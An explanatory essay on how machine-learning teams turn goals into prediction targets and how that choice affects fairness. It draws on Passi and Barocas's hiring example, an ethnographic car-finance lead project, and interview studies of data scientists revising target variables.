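# How data and questions shape each other in machine learning, and what this means for fairness

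## What it means to formulate a prediction problem

Machine learning is a family of methods for deriving rules from recorded examples instead of writing them by hand. Employers, banks and hospitals use such rules to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or extra care. These organizations start with a broad goal, such as hiring good staff or lending to reliable borrowers, and somebody has to turn it into a question that a computer can answer, about a quantity in the records. Researchers call this work problem formulation.

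Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, argued that the question a model is built to answer needs examining as well as the model itself. Most writing on the ethics of machine learning systems takes that question as given. They argued that the same goal can lead to different questions, and that whether a project is fair often depends on which one the team picks. They also argued that the goal guides the choice of data, and that the available data change what the goal comes to mean.

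### From "good" staff to predicted sales

Passi and Barocas give the example of a company that wants to hire sales staff. The company would like personable people, but it would struggle to define "personable", let alone measure it. It does have its employees' sales figures, so it defines a good employee as one who sells a lot, and the hiring problem becomes one of predicting how much an applicant would sell.

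The company can make this prediction with supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with their answers. It assembles records of its employees. Each record contains *features* (X), which are facts that an applicant could also supply, such as schooling and previous jobs, and a *label*, such as 1 if the employee's monthly sales passed some threshold and 0 if they did not. The outcome that the labels record is the *target variable*, Y. A learning algorithm then searches for a function f whose predictions, Ŷ = f(X), match the labels as closely as possible. Usually the function first computes a score R between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1 for somebody with those features, and then predicts Y = 1 for everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, show that with the best possible score,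 a cut-off of one half gives the fewest errors. A company that considers a bad hire worse than missing a good one should set the cut-off higher.

The company still cares about whether someone is a good member of the sales staff. This *construct*, Y*, is not in any column of the file. Recorded sales, Y, serve as a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the construct because it happens to have been recorded. The algorithm reduces disagreement between Ŷ and Y, but however well it does this, it does not narrow the gap between Y and Y*.

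*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) also mentions shorter production time and longer tenure as ways to define a good employee. An employer could instead use grades from annual reviews, which look more rounded but carry over any inconsistency in the managers' judgments. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US employment regulator, points out that reasonable people will disagree about these definitions, and that the choice among them can put legally protected groups at a greater or lesser disadvantage.

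People with technical training easily lose sight of the difference between construct and target. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine-learning class, to describe a prediction task in an area of their choice. In the group working on organ transplants, some described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, and others as predicting who *would* receive one at a given hospital. The second version can be answered from records, but it carries over the hospital's past practices.

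According to Black and colleagues, formulation includes choosing the target, deciding which features are acceptable as inputs, and deciding which population the predictions cover. Hiring complicates the last decision because sales figures exist only for people the company has already hired, while it wants predictions about people it hasn't.

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. It can mean a target variable that stands in for the thing of interest, as when sales stand in for quality. Writers on discrimination also use it for an input feature that reveals group membership. Evolv, a firm that predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was among its best predictors, but dropped it because that distance can track race in segregated cities.

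### Measuring fairness across groups

To check whether the model treats groups alike, researchers add a variable A for group membership and compare results across groups. In a hypothetical example, 200 people apply, 100 from group a and 100 from group b, and the company could learn how well each of them would have sold. The model assigns only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and the company selects everyone who scores 0.8.

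| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (selected) | 50, of whom 40 sell well | 20, of whom 16 sell well |
| Score 0.2 (rejected) | 50, of whom 10 would sell well | 80, of whom 16 would sell well |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 6% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system selects, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign, and here the ratio is only 40%. Raghavan and Kim (2026) note that courts apply such tests after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, while developers who adopt them as fairness metrics make them an objective for the model. Meeting that objective is little evidence of fairness by itself. Barocas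 and colleagues imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, at the same rate. The carelessly chosen hires then perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record.

The *true positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of a group's good sellers whom the model selects. The *false positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of its poor sellers whom the model selects. Scores are *calibrated* by group if P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. For example, among people with a score of 0.8, 80% in each group turn out to sell well.

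The invented model passes that last test: 40 of 50 and 16 of 20 are both 80%, and 10 of 50 and 16 of 80 are both 20%. It is also right about 80 people in each group. Yet a good seller from group b has a 50% chance of selection and a good seller from group a has 80%. Better engineering cannot, in general, make all these gaps vanish together. Write p for the share of a group with Y = 1. The share of selected people who turn out well is then

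TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Give two groups the same TPR and FPR but a different p, and this share has to differ, unless one of the two rates is zero. Barocas and colleagues prove the general result: where p differs between groups, a classifier that makes any false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values.

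The value of p depends on the target as well as the group, though debates about fairness often treat it as a fact about the groups alone. If a company predicts tenure instead of sales, p changes for each group, and the conflict may sharpen, ease or disappear. More generally, error rates and calibration are defined in terms of Y, not Y*. Barocas and colleagues accept that equalising error rates therefore does no good when the target is inadequate. They add that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using supervised learning for that decision.

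### Three routes from the target to unfairness

Passi and Barocas, building on the essay by Barocas and Selbst, give three reasons why the choice of target can determine whether a hiring model disadvantages a group.

The outcome being predicted may be more common in one group than in another. In the table, 50 people from group a and 32 from group b sell well, so even a flawless model would select them in that proportion and fall short of the four-fifths threshold. Choosing such a target is not by itself illegal discrimination, since the employer may have a sound reason to care about it. But an employer could pick a neutral-looking target because it tracks race or sex, which would be deliberate discrimination and hard to prove. Or it could, with no bad intent, pick a target that creates an avoidable gap, when another would have served the business at least as well and excluded fewer people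 from the disadvantaged group.

Another possibility is that the records are less accurate for one group. The standard example is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. Police records may list every arrest correctly and still misrepresent who commits crimes, because policing is uneven. Sales figures can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 18 of the people in group b who count as poor sellers are actually as capable as the good ones, and that employees like them have always had the worst territories. Suppose also that the model, trained on those employees' figures, gives all 18 the low score. Group b then contains 50 capable people, the same as group a. The model finds 16 of them, a true positive rate of 32%, while the company's own evaluation still shows 50%. Among the 80 people with a score of 0.2, over 42% are capable.

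The company could not detect this from its own tests, because the test records went through the same process as the training records and contain the same kind of errors. Passi and Barocas conclude that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". That is true for anyone who has only those labels, but the company could still discover the fault by obtaining an outside measurement of the construct.

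The choice of features is the remaining way a prediction problem can disadvantage a group. Even when an outcome is equally common and equally well recorded in two groups, it can be harder to predict for one of them. Barocas and Selbst told the regulator about employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. That reputation may be a poor indicator of skill at the job, and members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a model with that feature and few others will overlook capable people in those groups more often. Finer-grained information would help, but it costs money, and they left open whether the expense justifies assessing some people less accurately. Another option is to choose a target that the existing features predict about equally well for everyone.

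These problems have different remedies (changing the target, repairing the labels, or collecting better features), but they can produce similar disparities. A selection rate of 20% in group b against 50% in group a could mean that fewer people in group b sell well, or that the company's records undercount those who do. We cannot tell which from statistics computed from X, Y, Ŷ and A alone.

### Formulation as a step of its own

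Statisticians worried about this stage well before machine learning became common in hiring. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) complained that too many of his colleagues took a superficial view of what a client wanted to know, choosing techniques for their sound mathematical basis or convenient software without asking whether they were answering the question that mattered. He considered translating the client's problem into a statistical question one of the hardest parts of an analysis. The magazine *Significance* gives an example from the 1994 American baseball strike, when players and club owners disagreed about average salaries. If the players used the median and the owners the mean, both could calculate correctly and still disagree, because they were answering different questions.

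Computer scientists came to recognize the same stage through an interest in practical applications. Around 1989, a group dissatisfied with the lack of applied work in artificial intelligence began holding workshops on what they called knowledge discovery in databases. According to Passi and Barocas, the new field contributed less to algorithms than to the process around them. It used "knowledge discovery" for the whole process, from reworking a question into one that data could answer to interpreting the results, and "data mining" for the step of running the algorithm. Usama Fayyad, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro and Padhraic Smyth, three of the field's founders, wrote in 1996 that a large part of the effort in an application can go into asking the right question, and comparatively little into tuning the method.

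The field then tried to write the process down. The most widely adopted guide, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), came from a consortium that included the car maker DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS. Its first step is "business understanding", which means learning what the organisation wants and then converting that into a data-mining problem. Five more steps follow. The well-known diagram of the process is a circle because, as a summary from TU Dortmund stresses, the order of the steps is not strict and moving back and forth between them is "always required".

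Guides for practitioners have acknowledged for about 25 years that a project may have to return to its question. But Passi and Barocas object that the guides barely explain how to turn a goal into a prediction problem, and tend to treat this step as a conversation between managers and analysts at the start of a project.

### What the two-way claim says

Passi and Barocas argue that the question a project ends up with depends on the goal, the available data, which data people consider relevant, and the method they use to process the data. Teams adjust their objectives to fit the data as well as the data to fit their objectives.

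The two-way claim is stronger than the familiar warning that data can be biased. That warning treats Y* as settled and objects that Y departs from it, perhaps more for some groups than for others, so better records would answer the objection. On the two-way claim, the available data also change Y* itself, and cleaner data do not reverse that change. Suppose the sales company's records were perfect, with every sale credited to the right person, and every territory were equally rich. The warning about bias would no longer apply, but the company would still have gone from looking for personable people to looking for high sellers, because sales were what it had on file. If it had kept customers' ratings instead, "good" would have come to mean something else.

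Passi and Barocas use a dispute about American university admissions to distinguish their position from the claim that data dictate the goal. Some universities predict how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would persuade them to enroll, a practice known as financial-aid leveraging. For example, a university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would cover full tuition for one poor student and split it into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings the university an extra $240,000 over four years. One commentator, Jack Cook, blamed the goal, arguing that the same techniques would have given a different answer if the university had asked for the most diverse class with a given graduation rate. Another, Peter Danielson, thought that the technology itself was increasingly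 shaping how colleges recruit. Passi and Barocas think that both overlook how the question took shape, as people at the university worked out what would count as a good student and how to trade that off against revenue and diversity.

A sceptic could say that the sales company's goal did not change either, and that it still wants personable staff but has knowingly settled for second best. The hiring example is a thought experiment, so it cannot rule this out. But the company would behave differently in each case. If it had only settled, it would keep noticing that some of its best sellers are rude, and would count that against the model. If its goal had changed, it would describe the model's successes and failures in terms of sales, and the rudeness would not come up. To find out which happens, someone has to be present while a team works, as one of the two authors was for six months at a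 company with a car-finance business.

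## How available data changed the question in a car-finance project

DataVector is Passi and Barocas's name for a large American e-commerce and media group that owns businesses in fields such as health and cars. Samir Passi worked in its central data science team from June to November 2017. The team had eight to eleven members, including Passi, and took on projects for the group's businesses. Passi led two of these projects and worked on several others. His research material consisted of over 400 pages of notes, over 100 photographs, and more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives. The fieldwork lasted six months, not the eighteen reported in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025).

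Passi and Barocas chose to write about a project for CarCorp, one of DataVector's businesses, because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible in it. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) had already described the same project under different pseudonyms. That paper examines how people in a company come to trust or distrust a model, and it reports several events that the later paper leaves out.

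### From good leads to credit scores above 500

CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have little credit history or a low credit score, usually between 300 and 600 on a scale that runs to 850. Most of them fill in a form online, giving their address, job and mortgage, and sometimes the make of car they want. CarCorp sells these records, known as leads, to car dealers, few of whom have the money or skills to collect their own.

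Brian, CarCorp's project manager, wanted data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. His colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the applicant's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could get the applicant a loan, which they called financeability. Dealers had different rules for approving these loans, so a good lead for one dealer could be useless to another.

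This gave the team its first prediction problem. For each lead, a model would estimate how likely each dealer was to finance it, and CarCorp would send the lead to the dealer with the highest probability. To learn those probabilities, the model needed labels showing which applicants each dealer had accepted or turned down. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported the outcomes because they had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists decided they could not match leads to dealers with so few recorded decisions. They advised the business team to start collecting more, and in the meantime both teams looked for a way to predict financeability from the data they already had.

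The team had doubts about those data too. CarCorp gathered some leads itself and bought others from partner firms or at auction, and each source supplied different details. Alex, the data scientist on the project, noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He could not see why they would need this kind of loan and thought their records might be errors he should fix. The team's director and the group's chief technology officer stopped him, pointing out that people on good salaries can have debts or a past bankruptcy. If Alex had removed these people, the model would have learned from a different population.

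The business team hoped credit scores would help predict which applicants a dealer could finance. Ron, a business analyst, explained that two applicants could have the same age, income and housing costs but very different scores, and that a dealer might be able to finance only one of them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, and applicants had no reason to give consent to a company that does not make the lending decision. But some of CarCorp's suppliers attached an approximate score range to each lead, such as 476–525. CarCorp had ranges for about 100,000 leads, a tenth of the total. Adding them as a feature helped the analysts predict financeability better, so the business team asked whether machine learning could work out the range for the other nine-tenths. The analysts had already found this hard to do with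 traditional statistics.

A credit score had been one of several features that might help to predict a dealer's decision. It now became the target variable.

Suppliers had also divided the scale at different points. One would put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500, so Alex could not use the ranges as they stood. While he was trying to reconcile them, the analysts suggested a shortcut. Market research and word of mouth in the business indicated that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. If that was the only threshold that mattered, Alex could put ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 into a single class and ignore their overlap. The model would only have to predict whether a lead's score was above or below 500.

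Many leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddled the line. Alex tried several ways of separating them, but his best results were only slightly better than a coin flip. He thought the leads also contained too few useful features. The team tried free figures from the US tax authority on incomes, tax returns and house affordability by zip code, but none helped. It considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex said he could not tell whether the data would improve the model until he had them. The published description did not convince him, and the team decided against the purchase. The project stopped two months later.

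According to Passi and Jackson, Alex at one point reached an accuracy of 76% by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range. They define accuracy here as the share of leads the model placed above 500 that really were above it. They consider 76% better than chance, which they put at 50%. But the accuracy of picking leads at random would equal the share of all leads that are above 500, which they do not report.

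Deleting the leads with middle-range scores also made the test easier than the model's actual task. CarCorp wanted to use the model on leads with no recorded score, so it could not know which of them to leave out. Suppose the model marks 1,000 new leads as above 500, 300 of them are in the middle range, and half of those 300 actually score above 500. The model is then right about 532 of the other 700 (76%) and 150 of the 300, which is 68% overall.

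The business team was unimpressed with the results and wanted to know how the model had reached them. Alex had used a neural network, a kind of model whose individual predictions even specialists find hard to explain, and he did not think explaining them was very important. The director proposed a pilot test to see whether lenders found the selected leads any better, but the business team did not trust the model enough even for that. Passi and Barocas attribute the project's end to the failure to build an accurate model. The earlier account suggests that the lack of an explanation also contributed.

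### A chain of proxies

By the end, Alex was trying to predict something several steps removed from what Brian had asked for.

| Question | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| Which leads are good? | Colleagues disagreed, then settled on whether a dealer could finance the lead |
| Which dealer is likely to finance this lead? | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| What is this lead's credit score? | The recorded ranges overlapped |
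| Is the score above 500? | The models failed near 500, and the project stopped |

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision stood in for financeability, and financeability stood in for the quality of the lead. CarCorp cared about lead quality because it wanted to keep its dealers.

Every link in such a chain limits what a better model can achieve. Let c be the share of leads marked as above 500 that really are above it. Suppose that dealers finance a share a of the leads above 500 and a share b of those below, and that the model's verdict carries no further information about what dealers will do. Dealers will then finance a share

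c × a + (1 − c) × b

of the leads that CarCorp sends them. With the invented values a = 60% and b = 20%, Alex's 76% would give about 50%, and a perfect classifier would give 60%. Years of work on the model could therefore add no more than ten percentage points. Alex could improve only c. The difference between a and b depended on the dealers, and the records that would have revealed it were largely the ones whose absence had pushed the team towards credit scores in the first place.

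CarCorp had some evidence for that link, since the score ranges had improved its predictions of financeability. But it had used them alongside other features, so this was not enough evidence to justify replacing the dealer's decision with the score.

Passi and Barocas describe this process as a negotiated translation. People at CarCorp were still working out what their goal meant while they searched for a version they could model. In a faithful translation, the company would have settled the goal first, and its analysts would then have looked for the matching data problem. The outcome at CarCorp depended on who took part, which records existed and what other data would cost. Passi and Barocas say that the goal of better leads stayed recognizable while its practical meaning changed, and that lead quality was never a fixed quantity that analysts only had to measure.

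The best evidence for this is Ron's explanation of the failure. In an interview that November, he called it a problem of selection. People come to CarCorp because they have had trouble getting a loan, so nearly all of them have poor credit, for many reasons that the company's records do not capture, such as gambling or divorce. He thought that a model could distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but that CarCorp needed to distinguish one low score from another. That may well explain why credit scores around 500 are hard to predict, but it doesn't explain why the company found it hard to define a good lead or to find out which applicants its dealers had accepted.

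This is roughly how someone would talk if the goal itself had changed. But other parts of the same interview could also support the view that the team had only settled for second best. Ron described lead quality as the chance that a particular dealer could finance an applicant, and explained how a run of poor leads could drive a dealer away, so he had not forgotten the earlier questions. The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the two-way claim, in which the substitute became the standard by which Ron judged the project, although he could still say what it was a substitute for.

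### Which version would have been fairer?

If both versions had worked, they would have treated borrowers differently. Under the matching version, almost every applicant would have had some chance of a loan, because CarCorp would have looked for the dealer most likely to approve them, though it might still have dropped applicants whose best chance was below some minimum. But the model would have learned from dealers' past decisions, so CarCorp would have catered to the preferences reflected in those decisions, including any prejudices.

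Under the cut-off version, CarCorp would treat everyone with a predicted score above 500 as a good lead, including some kinds of people that dealers have tended to pass over. Dealers might start to consider these applicants. Applicants below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had financed similar people before.

In an invented example, Ana has a score of 480 and lives near a dealer who has often financed people like her. Ben has a score of 520 but comes from a neighborhood whose residents most dealers have turned down. Matching helps Ana and does little for Ben, while an accurate cut-off helps Ben and shuts out Ana. Someone has reason to prefer matching if they mainly want to give as many people as possible a chance of a loan, and the cut-off if they mainly want to stop dealers' past biases from carrying over. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which concern is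 more serious, and they leave the choice open.

The argument for the cut-off has a weakness that they do not discuss. The figure of 500 came from market research on whom dealers approve, so it reflects one of the dealers' preferences and ignores the rest, and dealers would still make the final decision on everyone CarCorp sent them. Credit scores are also less precise for some groups than for others, and less precise scores put more of a group's reliable borrowers below any cut-off. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of the American mortgage market, estimated that equal precision would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates for disadvantaged groups. The effect on car loans for people with poor credit could be larger or smaller.

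Both versions also reflected the dealer's point of view. None of the definitions of a good lead that came up at CarCorp concerned whether the loan would be good for the borrower.

The people on the project did not openly debate any of this. Passi and Barocas made the comparison themselves, and report that business requirements, the cost of data and the difficulty of the modeling shaped the formulation much more than anyone's ethical commitments did. For nearly 50 years, American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate, and in *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) consider the lenders' compliance programs probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. But CarCorp was not a lender, and Passi and Barocas do not mention any such program there.

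### A bad question, or a technology that invites it

In the dispute about financial-aid leveraging, Cook blamed the university's goal and Danielson blamed the technology. Passi and Barocas point out that both could be right, since a technology might encourage people to ask questions they would do better not to ask. But they find this compromise "strangely unhelpful" because it leaves out the work of formulating the question. They think people settle many of the ethical issues during that work.

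The history of college discounts gives Danielson only limited support. According to Washington Monthly, Ohio Wesleyan offered scholarships to strong applicants regardless of need, and other private colleges in the state responded with their own. Denison University, also in Ohio, considered such a program in the 1970s but rejected it, warning in 1977 of a "cut-throat competition with other schools to 'buy' talent". By the late 1980s, Denison was finding it hard to stay out of that competition. So colleges were already bidding for students before the first workshops on knowledge discovery in 1989.

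On the other hand, a college can offer a scholarship to anyone with high grades without knowing how a particular applicant will respond to a particular price. To predict that response, it needs records of earlier offers and a method for learning from them, so the technology may have allowed colleges to ask a new question in their existing competition for students. Wyner and Kurzweil, in *Rich Kids Are Eating Up the Financial Aid Pot*, cite a sample of 339 public universities, more than half of which at least doubled their spending on merit aid between 2001 and 2017. Those figures don't show how much of the growth came from better prediction and how much from competition between colleges.

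Some of the pressure came from what others chose to measure. The Atlantic noted that college rankings rely on statistics such as average test scores and graduation rates, and that colleges gain most by attracting high-scoring students from well-off families. A college that wants to rise in such a ranking can take its definition of a good student from those statistics.

Cook's remedy, to aim for the most diverse class with a given graduation rate, depends on the same kind of detail. Student Privacy Compass' *The Tangled Web of College Admissions, Data, and Privacy* warns that a college worried about its graduation rate could use past records to screen out applicants likely to drop out. Many of these would be poorer students, who tend to leave for financial reasons and could have stayed with the college's help. The diversity goal would restrain the college if its measure of diversity included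 family income, but might not otherwise.

Neither position fits CarCorp very well. Brian's request for better leads was not an obviously bad goal. The line at a credit score of 500 came from the analysts' knowledge of the market when Alex needed a way around overlapping ranges, and nothing about machine learning in general suggests it.

### How much weight one abandoned project can bear

Passi took notes on much of this as it happened. Alex's complaint about the 476–525 range dates from June 13, 2017, and the conversation about buying Experian's data from June 16, so the account does not depend wholly on what people remembered later. The notes are important because the company, as Passi and Jackson observed, documented its code much more carefully than its decisions about data. An outsider who arrived a year later might have found little trace of the earlier questions.

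Working in the team gave Passi access to conversations that an outside researcher would probably have missed, but it also affected what people said. DataVector hired Passi on the understanding that this was a research visit, and participants signed consent forms and could withdraw. Even so, business staff hesitated to criticize the data scientists in front of Passi, whom they saw as part of that team, and said things like "your team did its best". They may therefore have softened the reasons they gave for rejecting Alex's model. The interviewees that Passi and Jackson list all worked inside the group, so we know what dealers wanted only through CarCorp, and we have no accounts from borrowers.

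The project never produced a working system, so nobody gained or lost a loan because of it. The comparison between matching and the cut-off is therefore an argument about what would probably have happened to borrowers, not a measured effect. We also cannot infer from this one case how often available data change a question, because Passi and Barocas chose it for how clearly it shows the process. They say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at DataVector but give no details.

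Passi and Jackson describe one of the other projects, at a subsidiary that sells customer-management services and wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. One data scientist built a model from two years of monthly subscription data, and another used records of customers' daily actions on the platform, which the company overwrote each day. Only about 20% of the customers flagged by the first model actually left, and about 30% of those flagged by the second. Because the predictions were weak, the team stopped labeling each customer as likely or unlikely to leave and instead supplied a list in order of risk, so that the business could start with the customers at the top. The director said the aim was to make "a low 30% score" useful. This was the reverse of the change at CarCorp, where imperfect records led the team to replace a scale of more and less promising matches with a yes-or-no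 question. In both projects the team revised the question after seeing what its data could support. The subsidiary's project got further, since the business analysts agreed to a pilot test.

It is harder to say which influence mattered most at CarCorp. The data were missing mainly for business and legal reasons. Dealers had no incentive to report their decisions, the law protected exact scores, and Experian charged for its files. If CarCorp had offered dealers a discount in return for their approval records, it might have kept its first formulation. This does not refute the two-way claim, but it means that the available data partly result from earlier business decisions, and that a company can sometimes change what data it has.

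Later studies found similar patterns. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who also tended to start from the data they had and revise the target as problems came up. They describe what happened at CarCorp as a common move, which they call swapping. One of their interviewees also gave up on a project after finding no workable version of the question. Kross and Guo (2021), in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, heard from ten data scientists that clients sometimes arrive with a dataset before they have a clear question. One client had years of logs from wearable fitness devices and wanted to show that they were "significant". Both studies corroborate the CarCorp story but do not reproduce it, because they rely mainly on what people said about their own past work, and Kross and Guo did not cover machine-learning roles.

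CarCorp's reasons for stopping also look fairly ordinary. Chappidi and Singh (*To Build or Not to Build?*, 2026) surveyed practitioners and collected 12 abandoned projects, plus 5 that respondents thought their organizations should have abandoned. Technical trouble during development played a part in 14 of the 17, and ethical concerns in 3. The sample is small, and such projects seldom leave much documentation. One team tried to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labor abuse, but gave up while turning the problem into something it could model, partly because reliable labels were so hard to get. The respondent thought that news reports or a list of vessels known for illegal fishing could serve as a proxy, and would reconsider the project if the team could work closely with organizations on the front line.

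## How data scientists choose and revise what to predict

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists about how they settle on a target variable. The interviews took place between September and December 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Participants first described a past project, including how they knew they had picked the right target. The interviewers then gave them an imaginary task, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk", and a list of recorded outcomes to choose from. After participants had judged the options, the interviewers showed them how well a model could predict each one and asked them to judge the options again.

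Participants had kept adjusting the prediction task in their past projects until they were satisfied or had run out of ideas. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things from the materials at hand. They found that participants judged a prediction target by five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | A participant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the construct? | Time spent in an emergency department also depends on staffing and crowding, so it is a doubtful measure of how ill someone is |
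| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it well? | A researcher would not go ahead with a project whose model scored below a fixed minimum |
| Simplicity | Can the team explain and maintain it? | An essay-scoring team dropped a model with several outcomes because it made the code unreliable |
| Portability | Will it work elsewhere? | An animal-health project used coarse information so that its model could run at different clinics |
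| Resources | What will it cost? | The head of data science at a tutoring company would not test pupils more often, because tests take up lesson time |

### Five ways to change a target

When a target failed on one of these criteria, participants had five ways of responding.

*Piggybacking* means adopting a formulation that others have already used. A doctoral student working on university admissions proposed predicting whether an applicant's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. This makes results easy to compare, but a choice that suited one setting may not suit another. The director of the essay-scoring team learned this after using the field's usual measure of success. The model that did best on that measure never awarded the top mark of six, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get it. The team switched to a measure that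 gave students some chance of getting a six.

*Composing* means building one target out of several outcomes. A researcher who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students compared their school grades with the grades that their test scores would predict:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores.

The work ethic score is a student's actual grade average minus their predicted average, so a student predicted to average 3.4 who averaged 2.9 would score −0.5. The researcher taught a first-year class and noticed that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework. Students with higher scores also tended to stay in college and graduate. This is some evidence that the score measures work ethic, but an illness or an evening job could also lower a student's grades below the prediction and make them more likely to drop out. If poorer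 students more often have evening jobs, the score will more often count them as lacking work ethic.

*Swapping* means replacing the outcome altogether, as CarCorp did. A researcher studying complications of diabetes first tried to predict heart disease, found it hard, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The model's inputs included blood markers closely related to how the new outcome was defined, so it was unclear how much the model had really predicted. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model meant for a clinic.

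*Bridging* means predicting an outcome that is easy to measure and checking it against a better one that is rarely available. The head of data science at the tutoring company wanted to know whether new content helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools had shared reading-test scores. The team built a model that estimated reading ability from how students behaved in an early lesson, and checked its estimates against the available scores. This check applies to the other schools only to the extent that they resemble the ones that shared scores.

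*Refining* means adjusting the definition of an outcome. Another participant needed to label diseases in pets, for which there was no mature classification as there is for human patients. Working with a vet, the participant read clinical notes to find animals the current definition had misclassified, then added a rule, for example about white blood cells. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be wrong. With human patients, a team would also need to know whether most of those errors affected one group.

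### Why validity gives way first

Participants were stricter about performance than about validity. The researcher who devised the work-ethic measure, for example, wanted an AU-ROC of at least 0.7 before going ahead with a project. But participants often tolerated doubts about validity if a better target would have been complicated or expensive, especially when they considered the stakes low.

AU-ROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an analyst lowers the model's cut-off step by step and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with Y = 1 has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with Y = 0, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

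Like the error rates, this measure depends on Y, so a model can pass by predicting a poor target well. In the invented hiring example, where the model gives only two scores, the area is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. In group b, the true positive rate was 50% and the false positive rate about 6%, so the area is 0.72 and the model passes. If, as before, 18 of the people who count as poor sellers are as capable as the good ones, then the true positive rate measured against ability is 32%, the false positive rate is 8%, and the area falls to 0.62.

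Unlike performance, validity can't be measured with a single number, so someone has to judge it by weighing several kinds of evidence, which the next section describes. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably why participants were willing to compromise on validity but not on performance. They also describe "standard erosion", in which a team relaxes one criterion a little more each time it revises the target. They found signs of this in several projects but do not say how many.

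Colleagues can add to the pressure. One participant built a model that combined several signs of student "engagement", and considered it more valid than any single measure. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its results contradicted their beliefs about their new features, and they wanted to know what it was measuring. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data".

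### A project stopped despite good accuracy

One participant gave up a project because of a doubt about validity. This analyst wanted to flag patients at a general clinic who might have celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut. The first model predicted test results accurately. The analyst then realized that the patients with test results had already seemed ill to their doctors, but the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in.

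Suppose, for illustration, that the model catches 80% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 tested patients, 200 of whom have the disease, it flags 240 people, 160 of them correctly. Among 1,000 ordinary visitors, only 10 of whom have the disease, the same error rates produce 107 flags, 8 of them correct. In practice the error rates would probably be worse too, since the model has learned from people with noticeable symptoms and would now have to detect the disease in people without them. If doctors order the test less readily for some groups, the model will also have learned less about those groups.

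The team found no usable way around the problem, so the analyst stopped the project, although it had strong support and was moving towards completion. Unlike CarCorp's model, which had failed visibly, this one had good accuracy figures, and the analyst noticed the flaw only by comparing the people in the records with the people in the clinic. The analyst's personal interest in biostatistics helped, but the analyst learned only afterwards about case-control methods, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. According to Guerdan and colleagues, these methods were well suited to the data, so a team with different training might have saved the project.

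### An experiment on performance bias

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested whether performance figures cause people to choose less relevant targets, which interviews cannot establish. The participants were 48 students in scientific and technical subjects. All had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to a real problem.

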